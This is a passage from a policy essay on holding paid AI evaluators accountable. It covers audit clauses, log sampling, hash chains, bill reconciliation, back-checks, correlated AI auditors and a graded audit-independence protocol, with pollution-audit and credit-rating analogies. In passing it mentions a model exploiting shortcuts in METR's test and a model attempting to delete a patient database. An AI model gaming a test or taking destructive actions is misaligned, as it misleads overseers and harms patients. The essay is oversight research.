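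A right to complete copies is more useful, especially if the evaluator must deliver them after every test run without being asked. In the health-plan disputes, the obstruction began when the employer asked for data, and a hospital that already has the logs would not need permission to read them.

Evaluators can defeat this clause by delivering less than the full log, such as a dashboard of scores or a PDF that software cannot easily process. The Peterson Center on Healthcare (2026) told the Labor Department that employers need complete pricing and claims data in a format that is easy to analyse, because intermediaries have strong incentives to hide their income. Hospitals likewise need complete logs that are easy to analyse from evaluators. An evaluator could also leave out entire runs. If it has to number each run before starting, a jump from run 4 to run 7 would show that runs are missing.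 An evaluator might still make an unnumbered run, but the developer's usage records would show the extra requests.

A retention period stops the evaluator from deleting evidence before anyone looks at it. Its main weakness is that it may be too short. Owens & Minor first sued at least 15 months after asking for its data, so a twelve-month period could have expired before the case began. Flaws in a diagnostic model may take longer to come to light, since a missed tumour can take years to cause symptoms. Storage cost is a poor reason to delete text logs. Ten thousand one-megabyte transcripts (10 gigabytes) cost less than a dollar a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. The contract should also ban deletion during a dispute, or the evaluator can delay until the period ends.

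The notice period is how long the hospital must wait between announcing an audit and starting it. Evaluators need a few days to arrange access, but a long wait gives a dishonest evaluator time to alter or delete records. A clause that requires a "mutually convenient" date is worse, because it lets the evaluator postpone the audit indefinitely. The length of the notice period matters less if the hospital already holds copies of the records, since it can compare them with what the auditor finds.

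### Choice of auditor and reach to subcontractors

If the hospital can choose any auditor, the evaluator cannot steer it towards a lenient one. According to testimony to the Maine Legislature, many contracts with health-plan administrators limit which auditor the employer can choose and how many claims the auditor may check. Confidentiality agreements can have the same effect. The trustees of two union health funds allege that Anthem would release data only if they signed an agreement limiting how they used it and which types of adviser could see it, according to JD Supra. A judge dismissed their case in April 2024 but let them refile. In March 2026 the court refused to send the case to arbitration, according to Law360's *Trustees of the International Union of Bricklayers and Allied Craftworkers Local 1*.

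The federal law on pharmacy benefit managers passed in February 2026 is stricter about audits of drug rebates. According to Mintz (2026), the plan chooses the auditor, and the manager may not pay for the audit even indirectly, such as through credits it has given the plan. An evaluator that paid for a hospital's audit would save the hospital money, but it would also give the auditor a reason to please the evaluator, just as a developer's payment gives an evaluator a reason to please the developer.

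An audit right also has to cover subcontractors, because an evaluator can move records or income to a company the hospital has no contract with. An evaluator might hire doctors through a staffing agency to grade a model's answers, then tell the hospital that the grading records belong to the agency. The January 2025 guidance treats this kind of restriction on health-plan data as a gag clause, even if the plan never signed the contract that contains it. The 2026 law also lets plans audit rebates that separate companies collect from drug makers, according to Groom Law Group.

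The same law bars benefit managers from signing contracts with drug makers that would block the reports the managers must give their clients. AI evaluation needs a similar rule because developers' agreements can contain confidentiality clauses like OpenAI's. The hospital should ask the evaluator to promise that it has signed nothing that would prevent the disclosures their contract requires.

The evaluator's contract doesn't bind the developer. If the evaluator tests a model on the developer's servers, the hospital should have its own contract with the developer that gives it the right to the usage records, preferably signed before it buys the model.

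### Disclosure and repayment of income

The evaluator should disclose all income connected with the work, from any source and in any form. A clause that covers only "fees" leaves out credits, discounts, shares and mark-ups on graders, and may leave out income that depends on the evaluator's own decisions. *Employers Say United Health Double Dealt With Claims* (Brewer, 2026) reports that Kraft Heinz, Aramark and other employers sued UnitedHealth in October 2026, alleging that it regularly approved bogus medical claims and then collected undisclosed fees on those approvals. An evaluator that earns a margin on every test has a similar reason to recommend more testing. Since February 2026, US law has required nearly every company that serves an employer's health plan to disclose direct and indirect pay. No equivalent law covers AI evaluators, so the hospital has to write the requirement into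 its contract.

Evaluators can also hide a payment in a long list or describe it so vaguely that the client cannot judge its size. The contract should require them to disclose who made each payment, how much it was and what it was for.

Repayment of undisclosed income gives the evaluator a reason to be honest, but merely returning the money is too weak. Suppose an evaluator hides income X, the chance of discovery is p, and it must repay m times the amount if the hospital finds out. Its expected gain from hiding the income is

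X(1 − pm),

so hiding pays unless m is at least 1/p. If the evaluator hides $15,000 in credits from one of the developers it is testing and has a 25% chance of being caught, simple repayment (m = 1) leaves it with an expected gain of $11,250. Removing that gain takes fourfold repayment, or simple repayment plus the loss of another $45,000.

Courts in the US and England may refuse to enforce a contractual sum that looks like a punishment. The $45,000 is easier to defend as an estimate of the hospital's losses, such as the cost of having someone else repeat the test. The hospital could also require the evaluator to accept a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the client's interests first. In Aramark's case against QCC, the judge ruled that Aramark could seek any profits QCC made from misconduct, as well as compensation for Aramark's own losses. That ruling relied on a federal law about employee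 benefits, so its reasoning would not automatically apply to AI evaluation.

### Handover at the end

A handover clause lets a new evaluator compare the hospital's old and new scores, which makes it easier for the hospital to switch. A departing evaluator has little reason to cooperate, and may charge for exporting the logs, deliver files that only its own software can open, or leave out the scoring rules. Having the new evaluator recalculate the reported scores from the logs alone would expose most of these problems, and the hospital can hold back part of the departing evaluator's fee until this succeeds.

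### The EU's mandatory audit rights

Employers and hospitals have to negotiate most of these clauses. In finance, the European Union (2022) made some of them compulsory through its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Under Article 30, if a technology supplier's service supports a critical or important function of a financial firm, the contract must give the firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They may also copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the supplier's operations, and other contracts may not limit these rights. The European Union's *Preamble 71 To 80, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* adds that such contracts should include an exit plan with a mandatory transition period.

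Giving the regulator rights in a private contract could help in AI evaluation too. A law could require every contract between a developer and an evaluator to let a regulator inspect the logs, even though the regulator neither pays for the evaluation nor signs the contract.

Article 30 has exceptions that a supplier could exploit. The supplier and its client can agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect the rights of other clients. This is reasonable when many banks share the same servers, but a large cloud company could claim that inspecting most of its systems would affect other clients. Very small financial firms may also agree to delegate their audit rights to an independent third party appointed by the supplier, which saves money but means they can't freely choose their auditor.

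Little public evidence exists so far on how often firms use these rights or what they find. The early difficulties were mostly about paperwork. About six months before the deadline, Deloitte warned that many firms had hundreds or thousands of contracts to amend, though it was promoting a webinar on the subject at the time. Someone also submitted a question to EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, arguing that the word "unrestricted" seems to contradict Finland's law on electronic communications.

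DORA therefore shows that lawmakers can require strong audit rights in contracts across a whole industry, but it does not yet show that those rights work. A small bank may still hesitate to inspect a cloud company it cannot easily replace.

### Objections and safeguards

Evaluation logs can contain sensitive patient information. This is a good reason to remove identifying details before an outside auditor sees the logs, but it hardly justifies withholding them from a hospital that supplied the patient records.

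Evaluators may also say that their prices and methods are trade secrets. Some large insurers say this about the information in claims data, according to HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers. In June 2026 the benefit manager Express Scripts sued to stop a Texas university system from releasing its full contract, including prices, in response to a public request, according to National Law Review's *PBM Challenges Public Disclosure Laws in Texas to Protect Confidential Information* (2026). Letting the university's own auditor read the contract would not have revealed those prices to competitors. The ban on gag clauses also treats public disclosure separately, by allowing reasonable limits on it.

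Leaked test questions are a more serious problem. Suppose an evaluator spends $500,000 on 1,000 private X-ray cases, including what it pays specialists for the correct diagnoses. If a developer gets the answers and trains on them, the collection becomes almost useless for testing that developer's models. The leak also harms other clients, because their future evaluations depend on the same cases.

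An evaluator could show its private cases to an auditor in a secure reading room. In US patent cases, experts often read the other side's source code this way, in a locked room on a computer with no internet connection. But reading rooms are slow, they limit the auditor's software, and the evaluator may be able to see which records the auditor examines. They are also easy to abuse, which is why the 2025 guidance objects to administrators that offer claims data only on their premises. The hospital should accept a reading room only for the private questions and answers, and receive everything else directly.

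A neutral custodian, paid by both sides, can hold the private material instead. If the evaluator deposits the material on the day of the test, the evaluator cannot change the answers later, and the hospital cannot leak them because it never receives them. A cheaper method uses a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. The evaluator gives the hospital the hash on the day of the test, and an auditor can later recompute it from the evaluator's file. If the two hashes differ, someone has altered the file. Neither method shows whether the evaluator's original records were accurate, and the hash is useless if the evaluator loses or destroys the file.

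The auditor must promise to keep the questions secret from outsiders, but the promise should not restrict what it tells the hospital about its findings. The contract should also bar the auditor from working for the developer for a period after the audit.

The remaining objection to audits is the money and time they take. A $40,000 audit would add 13% to the cost of a $300,000 evaluation, and a small evaluator might have to answer several clients' auditors in the same month. Clients that use the same evaluator could share an audit of its income and question bank. It also helps if the evaluator must reimburse the hospital for an audit that finds undisclosed income. Paying the auditor a share of the money it recovers is riskier because, like a bounty for reported flaws, it encourages false alarms.

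### Model schedule for a hospital

Suppose a hospital pays an evaluator $300,000 to test a model for detecting lung cancer on chest X-rays. The test uses 3,000 X-rays from the hospital's archive and 1,000 from the evaluator's private collection. The model runs on the developer's servers. The first eleven clauses belong in the hospital's contract with the evaluator, and the last belongs in its contract with the developer.

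| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| 1. Ownership | The hospital owns the log of every run: inputs, model version, settings, outputs, errors, grading instructions and scores. The evaluator keeps ownership of its 1,000 private cases. |
| 2. Copies | The evaluator numbers each run before starting it and delivers the log within five business days, in a format that ordinary software can read. This includes failed and abandoned runs. |
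| 3. Private cases | The evaluator delivers the outputs, scores and errors for these cases. On the day of the test it deposits the X-rays and correct diagnoses with a custodian that both sides choose and pay equally. |
| 4. Retention | The evaluator and custodian keep their records while the hospital uses the model and for ten years afterwards. Nobody deletes anything during a dispute. |
| 5. Auditor | The hospital chooses and pays the auditor. The evaluator may object only if the auditor competes with it or has worked for the developer in the past two years. |
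| 6. Notice | The hospital gives five business days' notice. The evaluator stops all deletion as soon as it receives the notice. |
| 7. Subcontractors | Every subcontractor accepts clauses 2 and 4 to 6. The evaluator confirms that no other agreement prevents it from complying with this schedule. |
| 8. Income | Before signing and every six months, the evaluator lists all payments, credits, discounts, shares and job talks involving the developer or its competitors, and any margin on this work. It gives names and amounts. |
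| 9. Repayment | The evaluator repays undisclosed income and the cost of the audit that found it. It also pays $45,000 towards repeating the test, and the hospital may end the contract. |
| 10. Handover | The evaluator delivers any missing logs within ten business days and answers questions for three months. The hospital holds back $45,000 of the fee until a new evaluator can calculate the reported scores from the logs. |
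| 11. Confidentiality | The auditor may report all its findings to the hospital. It may not reveal private cases to anyone else, or work for the developer for two years. |
| 12. Developer's records | The developer gives the hospital the model version and the number of requests for each day of testing. |

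## Testing whether an evaluator's report is true

Under the model contract, the hospital would receive at least 4,000 records, one for each X-ray, and someone would still have to compare them with the evaluator's report. Checking every record could cost nearly as much as the evaluation. Checking a random sample is much cheaper and often good enough.

### Re-scoring a sample

The auditor picks records at random, scores the model's raw output again and compares the result with the evaluator's score. If a fraction f of the records are wrong, each pick has a 1 − f chance of being a correct one. The chance that n picks include at least one wrong record is therefore

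1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 2% of records are wrong, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong record. That chance is about the same for a log of 4,000 records as for one of 400,000.

Small samples work because an evaluator has to falsify many records to change a score by much. Lowering a score from 60% to 40% means falsifying 20% of the records, and checking 14 records at random would reveal the falsification with about 95% probability.

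A random sample is likely to miss rare events. If the model tried to delete a patient database in one run out of 4,000, a sample of 150 has less than a 4% chance of including that run. The auditor should therefore also look for suspicious records. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests reading runs that succeeded in surprisingly few steps, hit a limit or only just passed. The auditor has to keep these runs separate from the random sample, because adding them would distort an estimate of the overall error rate.

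The auditor also has to read the records, because rerunning the evaluator's scoring program would repeat any mistake in it. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list a scoring bug that lowered one Claude model's result by 16%. They also read the logs of a test in which AI agents act as airline customer service staff, and found that faulty or ambiguous tasks had caused the test to understate the agents' reliability by nearly 50%.

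Human review can also lower scores. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which at first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then removed the successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut, and the estimate fell to about six hours.

### Finding records that are missing

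The sampling formula works only if the auditor draws from the complete log. If the evaluator chooses the 150 records, it can choose good ones. Kraft Heinz accused Aetna of doing this with its claims data. Deleting records is harder to notice. Suppose a model succeeds in 400 of 1,000 attempts, and the evaluator deletes 100 of the failures. The score rises from 40% to 44%, and the auditor could re-score all 900 remaining records without finding anything wrong.

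Honest evaluators also leave records out. Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of METR and two government institutes, removed empty and incomplete runs from their worked example, then checked that each combination of model and test had the same number of samples. The principal needs to know which runs the evaluator left out and whether it chose the exclusion rule before seeing the scores.

A test plan fixed in advance answers the second question by stating the tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the allowed reasons for dropping a run. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, covers whether a publicly verifiable, timestamped plan set out the criteria for excluding tasks. The economist John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that such plans have little benefit when rerunning an AI experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments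 with AI Agents* (2026) argues in response that low cost makes them more necessary. That seems right for paid evaluators, since one that can rerun a test cheaply can repeat it until the client likes the score.

Plans have a loophole because evaluators need practice runs and could relabel a disappointing final run as practice. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of ten governments and government bodies), suggests using 70–80% of the test items to tune prompts and settings and keeping the rest for the final test. It also recommends tagging each log with the purpose of the run. The tag is much better evidence if the evaluator has to record it before the run starts.

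Hash chains make it hard to change tags or delete runs later. In a chain, the evaluator computes each record's hash, or short code, from the record itself and the previous hash:

h_i = H(r_i, h_(i−1)),

where r_i is record i and H is the hash function. If the evaluator deletes record 37, every later hash stops matching. It could recompute the rest of the chain in seconds, so the chain is useful only if someone else already holds one of the later hashes. Once the hospital has h_500, the evaluator cannot alter any of the first 500 records without the hospital being able to tell.

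For very long logs, a Merkle tree is more convenient. It hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one code remains. To prove that a record is in the log, the evaluator needs to show only a few hashes on the path from that record to the top. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a proof takes three kilobytes for a log of 80 million events. The public registers of website security certificates already use this method.

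Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) surveyed the documentation of eleven tools that record what AI agents do and found none that would reveal later tampering. The paper's own system, NovaFabric, detected all three kinds of tampering in its tests. However, it captured only about 65% of the evidence that each test scenario called for, and anyone who holds its signing key can sign a false record. An evaluator can also leave a bad run out of the log, and the chain of records will still be valid.

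A neutral custodian can make selective logging harder by taking a copy of each record as the run finishes. An evaluator that instead deposits everything on Friday can look at the week's scores and decide what to leave out. The check is stronger if the evaluator also sends the custodian each run's number before the run starts. The custodian can store encrypted copies without ever seeing the private questions.

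*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the test inside sealed hardware that signs a statement of which program ran and what it produced. Its prototype ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1. The signed statement makes it much harder to invent a result, but an evaluator could still run the test repeatedly and publish only the best result unless the hardware reports every run.

### Comparing the log with the bills

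When an evaluator uses a commercial model, the company that supplies the model also has a record of that use, because it charges for it. If the evaluator runs the model itself on rented computers, the company that rents them out has a similar record.

Suppose a hospital hires an evaluator to test a chatbot on 400 patient cases, three times each. Each of the 1,200 runs sends one request to the developer's servers. The evaluator agrees to pass on the developer's charges at cost. After the test, the hospital collects three documents.

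| Document | Runs | Price per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's log | 1,200 | – | – |
| Developer's usage statement | 1,600 | $4 | $6,400 |
| Evaluator's bill to the hospital | 1,800 | $5 | $9,000 |

The log matches the plan exactly, so the hospital would have suspected nothing from the log alone. But the developer recorded 400 more runs than the evaluator logged. The test has 400 cases, which suggests that the evaluator ran the whole test four times and logged only three.

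The bill is also $2,600 too high. The evaluator overcharged by $1 for each of the 1,600 real runs ($1,600) and charged $5 each for 200 runs that never happened ($1,000). The hospital could also dispute the $1,600 cost of the 400 unlogged runs because they were not in the plan.

The hospital can work out how much the missing runs could change the score. If the chatbot gave the right answer in 888 of the 1,200 logged runs, its reported score is 74%. With the missing pass of 400 cases included, the score would be 55.5% if the chatbot got them all wrong and 80.5% if it got them all right. If the hospital requires 70%, it should not buy the chatbot until it has seen the missing records.

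A mismatch between the totals may have an innocent explanation, such as retries after a network failure, practice runs, or another client's work on the same account. A separate account for each contract would rule out the last. The hospital should also match individual requests by time and identification number, because totals can agree by accident or by design, as they would if an evaluator dropped 400 runs and invented 400 others.

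The supplier's records may be wrong as well. Models often generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and suppliers charge for it by the token, a small chunk of text. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested three methods for checking these charges. Under one, a dishonest supplier could inflate the count of hidden tokens by an average of 1,469% without detection. Even when the customer could read all the reasoning, a supplier could overstate the count by about 51%. Reconciling the number of requests is therefore safer than reconciling the number of tokens. However, *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that suppliers could also inflate the number of calls that an AI agent makes out of the customer's sight.

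The developer may want the evaluator to drop bad runs, and could then supply a usage statement that matches the shortened log. Hoque and colleagues conclude that a sound check needs evidence the supplier does not control. One option is to send every request through a relay that the custodian runs and have the custodian count the requests. When the developer hires the evaluator, the public normally sees neither the log nor the usage statement, so a regulator would have to compare them.

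### Repeating the test

A back-check can expose problems that logs do not, such as a half-hearted attempt to bring out a dangerous ability. But AI models are hard to test twice, because the model that the first evaluator tested may no longer be available. In Gujarat, a second pollution auditor could return to the same chimney.

The same model can give different answers on different days. According to the International Network's guidance, outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how suppliers group requests from different customers. Suppliers may also change a model's configuration without changing its name, or run a compressed version to save money. The developer should therefore keep a frozen copy of the tested model for back-checks. The back-checker can look for changes by resending some of the original prompts and comparing the answers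 with the log.

Undisclosed scaffolding can matter even more. Scaffolding, also called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps notes for it and lets it retry after errors. The token limit, which caps how much text the model may generate, also matters. OpenAI's playbook cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. A back-checker that does not know the original limit could easily mistake the effect of a different one for dishonesty. OpenAI recommends that reports disclose the scaffolding, token limit and number of attempts where security and confidentiality allow.

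The back-checker also has to decide whether to use the first evaluator's code. Rerunning that code is the best way to find out whether the evaluator reported its results honestly, but it repeats any flaws in the test. An independent method is a better test of whether the conclusion is true, but a different result is weaker evidence that the evaluator was dishonest. For an important report, the principal might pay for both a small rerun with the original code and an independent test.

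A confidence interval shows whether two scores differ by more than chance would explain. If the first evaluator reports a success rate p₁ from n₁ attempts and the back-checker finds p₂ from n₂, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model solved 40% of 400 hacking tasks, and a back-checker also makes 400 attempts.

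| Back-check result | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5 points | −2 to 12 points |
| 52% | 12 points | 5 to 19 points |

The first interval includes zero, so chance could explain the difference. The second does not, so the difference probably has another cause, whether the model, the scaffolding, the scoring or the evaluator's honesty. The formula treats every attempt as independent. If both parties used the same tasks, comparing results task by task gives a narrower interval. If they used different tasks and tried each one several times, the true interval is wider than the formula's.

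A back-check of this size cannot detect an evaluator that lowers its scores by three points. Narrowing the margin of error to three points would take about 2,000 attempts by each party. But the principal can look for a pattern across reports. If ten back-checks in a row find more dangerous ability than the same evaluator reported, chance is a poor explanation even if every difference is small, because ten honest scores would all err in that direction only about once in a thousand times. The evaluator might have weaker scaffolding than the back-checker, however, so the principal should check the logs before accusing it of misreporting.

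One large difference doesn't prove that a report is false either. A principal that back-checks ten honest reports has a 40% chance of finding at least one difference outside its 95% interval. It makes sense to respond to such a difference with a full log audit and to penalise the evaluator only for what the audit finds.

### AI models as auditors

A large evaluation can produce more text than any team could read, so evaluators increasingly use AI models to search their logs. Principals can do the same, and may use two different models in the hope that the second will catch what the first misses.

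How much the second model helps depends on whether the two miss the same things. If they miss faults with probabilities a and b, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss a fault with probability

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

Suppose two models each miss 20% of faults. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same 4% of faults. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, that share rises to 12%. Out of 1,000 faults, the first model misses 200, and the second catches 80 of those instead of the 160 it would catch if the misses were independent.

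Researchers have measured high correlations, but on simpler tasks than auditing. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check product descriptions for online shops.

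| Study | Models | Average correlation between errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 |
| Hossain and colleagues | A frontier model and a small open-weight model | 0.07 |
| *SynthAVE* | Same family | 0.53 |
| *SynthAVE* | Different families | 0.34 |

A panel of n models with average correlation ρ is equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models, so Kohli's nine models were equivalent to about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent models of the same quality would have been right almost always.

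The evidence is mixed on whether using a different vendor helps. *SynthAVE* found that it did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 350 models, also found that it did, although the more accurate models tended to share errors regardless of who built them. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between frontier models from the same company and those from different companies. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Qwen model and a Gemma model overlapped more than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

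A weaker model can therefore be the better second checker. In Hossain and colleagues' main comparison, the frontier models erred about 8% of the time and the open-weight models about 34%. If those rates and correlations carried over to missed faults, two frontier models would both miss 4.8% of faults, while a frontier model and an open-weight one would both miss only 3.6%. The open-weight model would raise many more false alarms, which someone would have to check. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples. An auditor could do this by planting known faults in a copy of the log and recording which ones each model misses.

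Ordinary code is a better second checker when someone can write down exactly what counts as a violation. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), an AI judge that read transcripts missed 37 of 96 safety violations that fixed rules caught. On a smaller set of 27, the judge missed the same 12 violations with or without the complete server logs.

### Grading an audit's independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) combines these concerns in an audit protocol first published in September. The protocol grades an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, what the auditor's AI shares with the system it audits, and how hard the evidence is to fake.

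| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared AI components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | Different vendor and tools | Signed, hash-based logs with an outside witness |
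| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor | No shared AI model, and an independent source of data | Records signed by sealed hardware as it produces them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor that used the developer's model to read the developer's own account would get 0. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack could get at most 1, because OpenAI controlled the logs. If a developer won't reveal which components it uses, the second grade cannot exceed 1. The protocol requires a named person to sign the conclusion, so an AI auditor cannot issue it alone.

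Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how well different audits would work, using assumed values instead of measurements. In their calculation, an outside firm that uses the audited company's AI model reports only 8.9% of the faults it is worst at finding, while an internal team with a different model and better evidence reports 51.6%. This does not settle whether the choice of AI matters more than who pays, because the result depends on the assumption that the internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds. If the team reported fewer than about 10%, the outside firm would do better. An auditor with a strong reason to stay silent might well report that few.

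The overall grade can also mislead. The internal team gets a 1, yet in the model it does better than an audit graded 2 in every column. That audit reports 45.8% of the faults it is worst at finding. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades.

High-grade evidence can still be incomplete. A company that applied the grades to its own register of 3,413 web addresses had to exclude 82 because it might have recorded only part of the page, and a hash of a partial page is still valid. The protocol therefore calls for each important record to come with a statement of whether the recording finished, what population the record came from, and what the evaluator excluded and why. In the chatbot example, an honest statement would have listed the 400 missing runs.

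## Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator

In Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, an auditor gets the top grade for control only if a third party both appoints and pays it. Hardly any AI evaluator works that way. The best evidence on whether this arrangement would help comes from factories in western India, where researchers stopped half of them from choosing and paying their own pollution auditors.

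### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit an outside audit every year, because the state's own inspections were not working. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and send the readings to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

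The scheme's safeguards required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be decertified for a false report. Even so, a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. The average plant that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500), while taking the readings properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were apparently not taking all the readings.

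Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the board from 2009. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions, and about half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
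- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks of a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

The researchers also back-checked some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulate matter, a major air pollutant, but the back-checks found 59%. They had placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the back-checks found 19%.

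Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

The plants under the new rules also polluted less. Their average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. (The researchers belong to J-PAL, a research network.) A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped.

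Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because plants cleaned up where a truthful report was likely to bring a serious penalty. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest report on an AI model may likewise change little if nobody acts on it.

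### Which part of the reform mattered

Each rule's contribution is unknown because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package. There were too few plants to test the rules separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work alone. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. Back-checks do less if plants still choose their auditors, because auditors can still win work by being known as lenient. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking the readings. The package changed several quantities in the earlier honesty condition at once.

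The evidence for the separate effects of accuracy pay and back-checks is weaker. Reported pollution in the treatment group fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. This suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, although no randomised comparison isolates it. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

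In the second year of the experiment, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firms reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen them. The reform therefore changed how existing auditors reported, rather than only attracting honest ones. This is encouraging for AI evaluation, where experienced people are few and replacing them would take years.

Gujarat adopted only part of the package that the 80% figure describes. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed amount. The board had also approved on-site back-checks, but according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), they had not begun by 2019, and officials were reviewing the reports themselves. 3ie, which funded the study, could not establish why, but suggested a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Two other states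 considered similar schemes but did not adopt them.

In the version that Gujarat kept, the plant still pays the auditor but no longer chooses the auditor or the price. AI developers could similarly pay a standard fee for an evaluator that someone else picks.

Random assignment would be harder in AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all measure the same pollutants, whereas an evaluator that specialises in pathogens cannot replace one that studies deception. If only two organisations can do a particular test, the developer will soon know both well. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client takes a lot of work, which seems sensible for embedded evaluators. Accuracy pay also rewards agreement with the back-checker, so an evaluator and a back-checker that used the same weak method would both look accurate.

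A developer could also refuse to admit the evaluator. Plants in Gujarat risked closure if they submitted no audit, yet about 30% submitted none in a typical year. A voluntary scheme for AI would have even less power to make a developer accept an assigned evaluator it disliked.

### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

Credit ratings offer evidence from a market in which the payer changed. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. For most of the twentieth century, agencies sold their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. One common explanation is that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying. Issuers had also become more willing to pay, because investors wanted reassurance after the railway company Penn Central went bankrupt in 1970.

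Moody's began charging issuers instead of investors for corporate bond ratings before its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P), which followed in 1974. In a 2012 paper, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds to see whether it mattered who paid. While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Once issuers paid both, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because it could expect higher fees or the bond's credit quality was low.

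Comparing ratings of the same bond rules out many other explanations, such as a change in the economy that affected both agencies. The higher ratings could still be right, since an issuer that pays might also share more information. But better information should lower some ratings as well as raise others, and it would not obviously raise ratings more for the bonds with the largest fees.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

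Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro modelled this market in 2012. In their model, an agency can inflate its rating to win the issuer's business, at the risk of damaging its reputation if the investment fails. The issuer sees a rating before deciding whether to buy it, and some investors take published ratings at face value. Agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when more investors are trusting and failures are rarer. Competition can make matters worse, because an issuer that dislikes one rating can ask another agency.

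Shopping around for credit ratings can mislead investors even if every agency is honest, and the same is true of AI evaluations. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each honest evaluator independently has a 10% chance of missing it. A developer that hires one evaluator has a 10% chance of getting a clean report. If it hires three and publishes only the best report, the chance is 27%, and with five it is 41%. More competition between evaluators would therefore give the public worse information unless the developer had to publish every report, or at least reveal how many it had commissioned.

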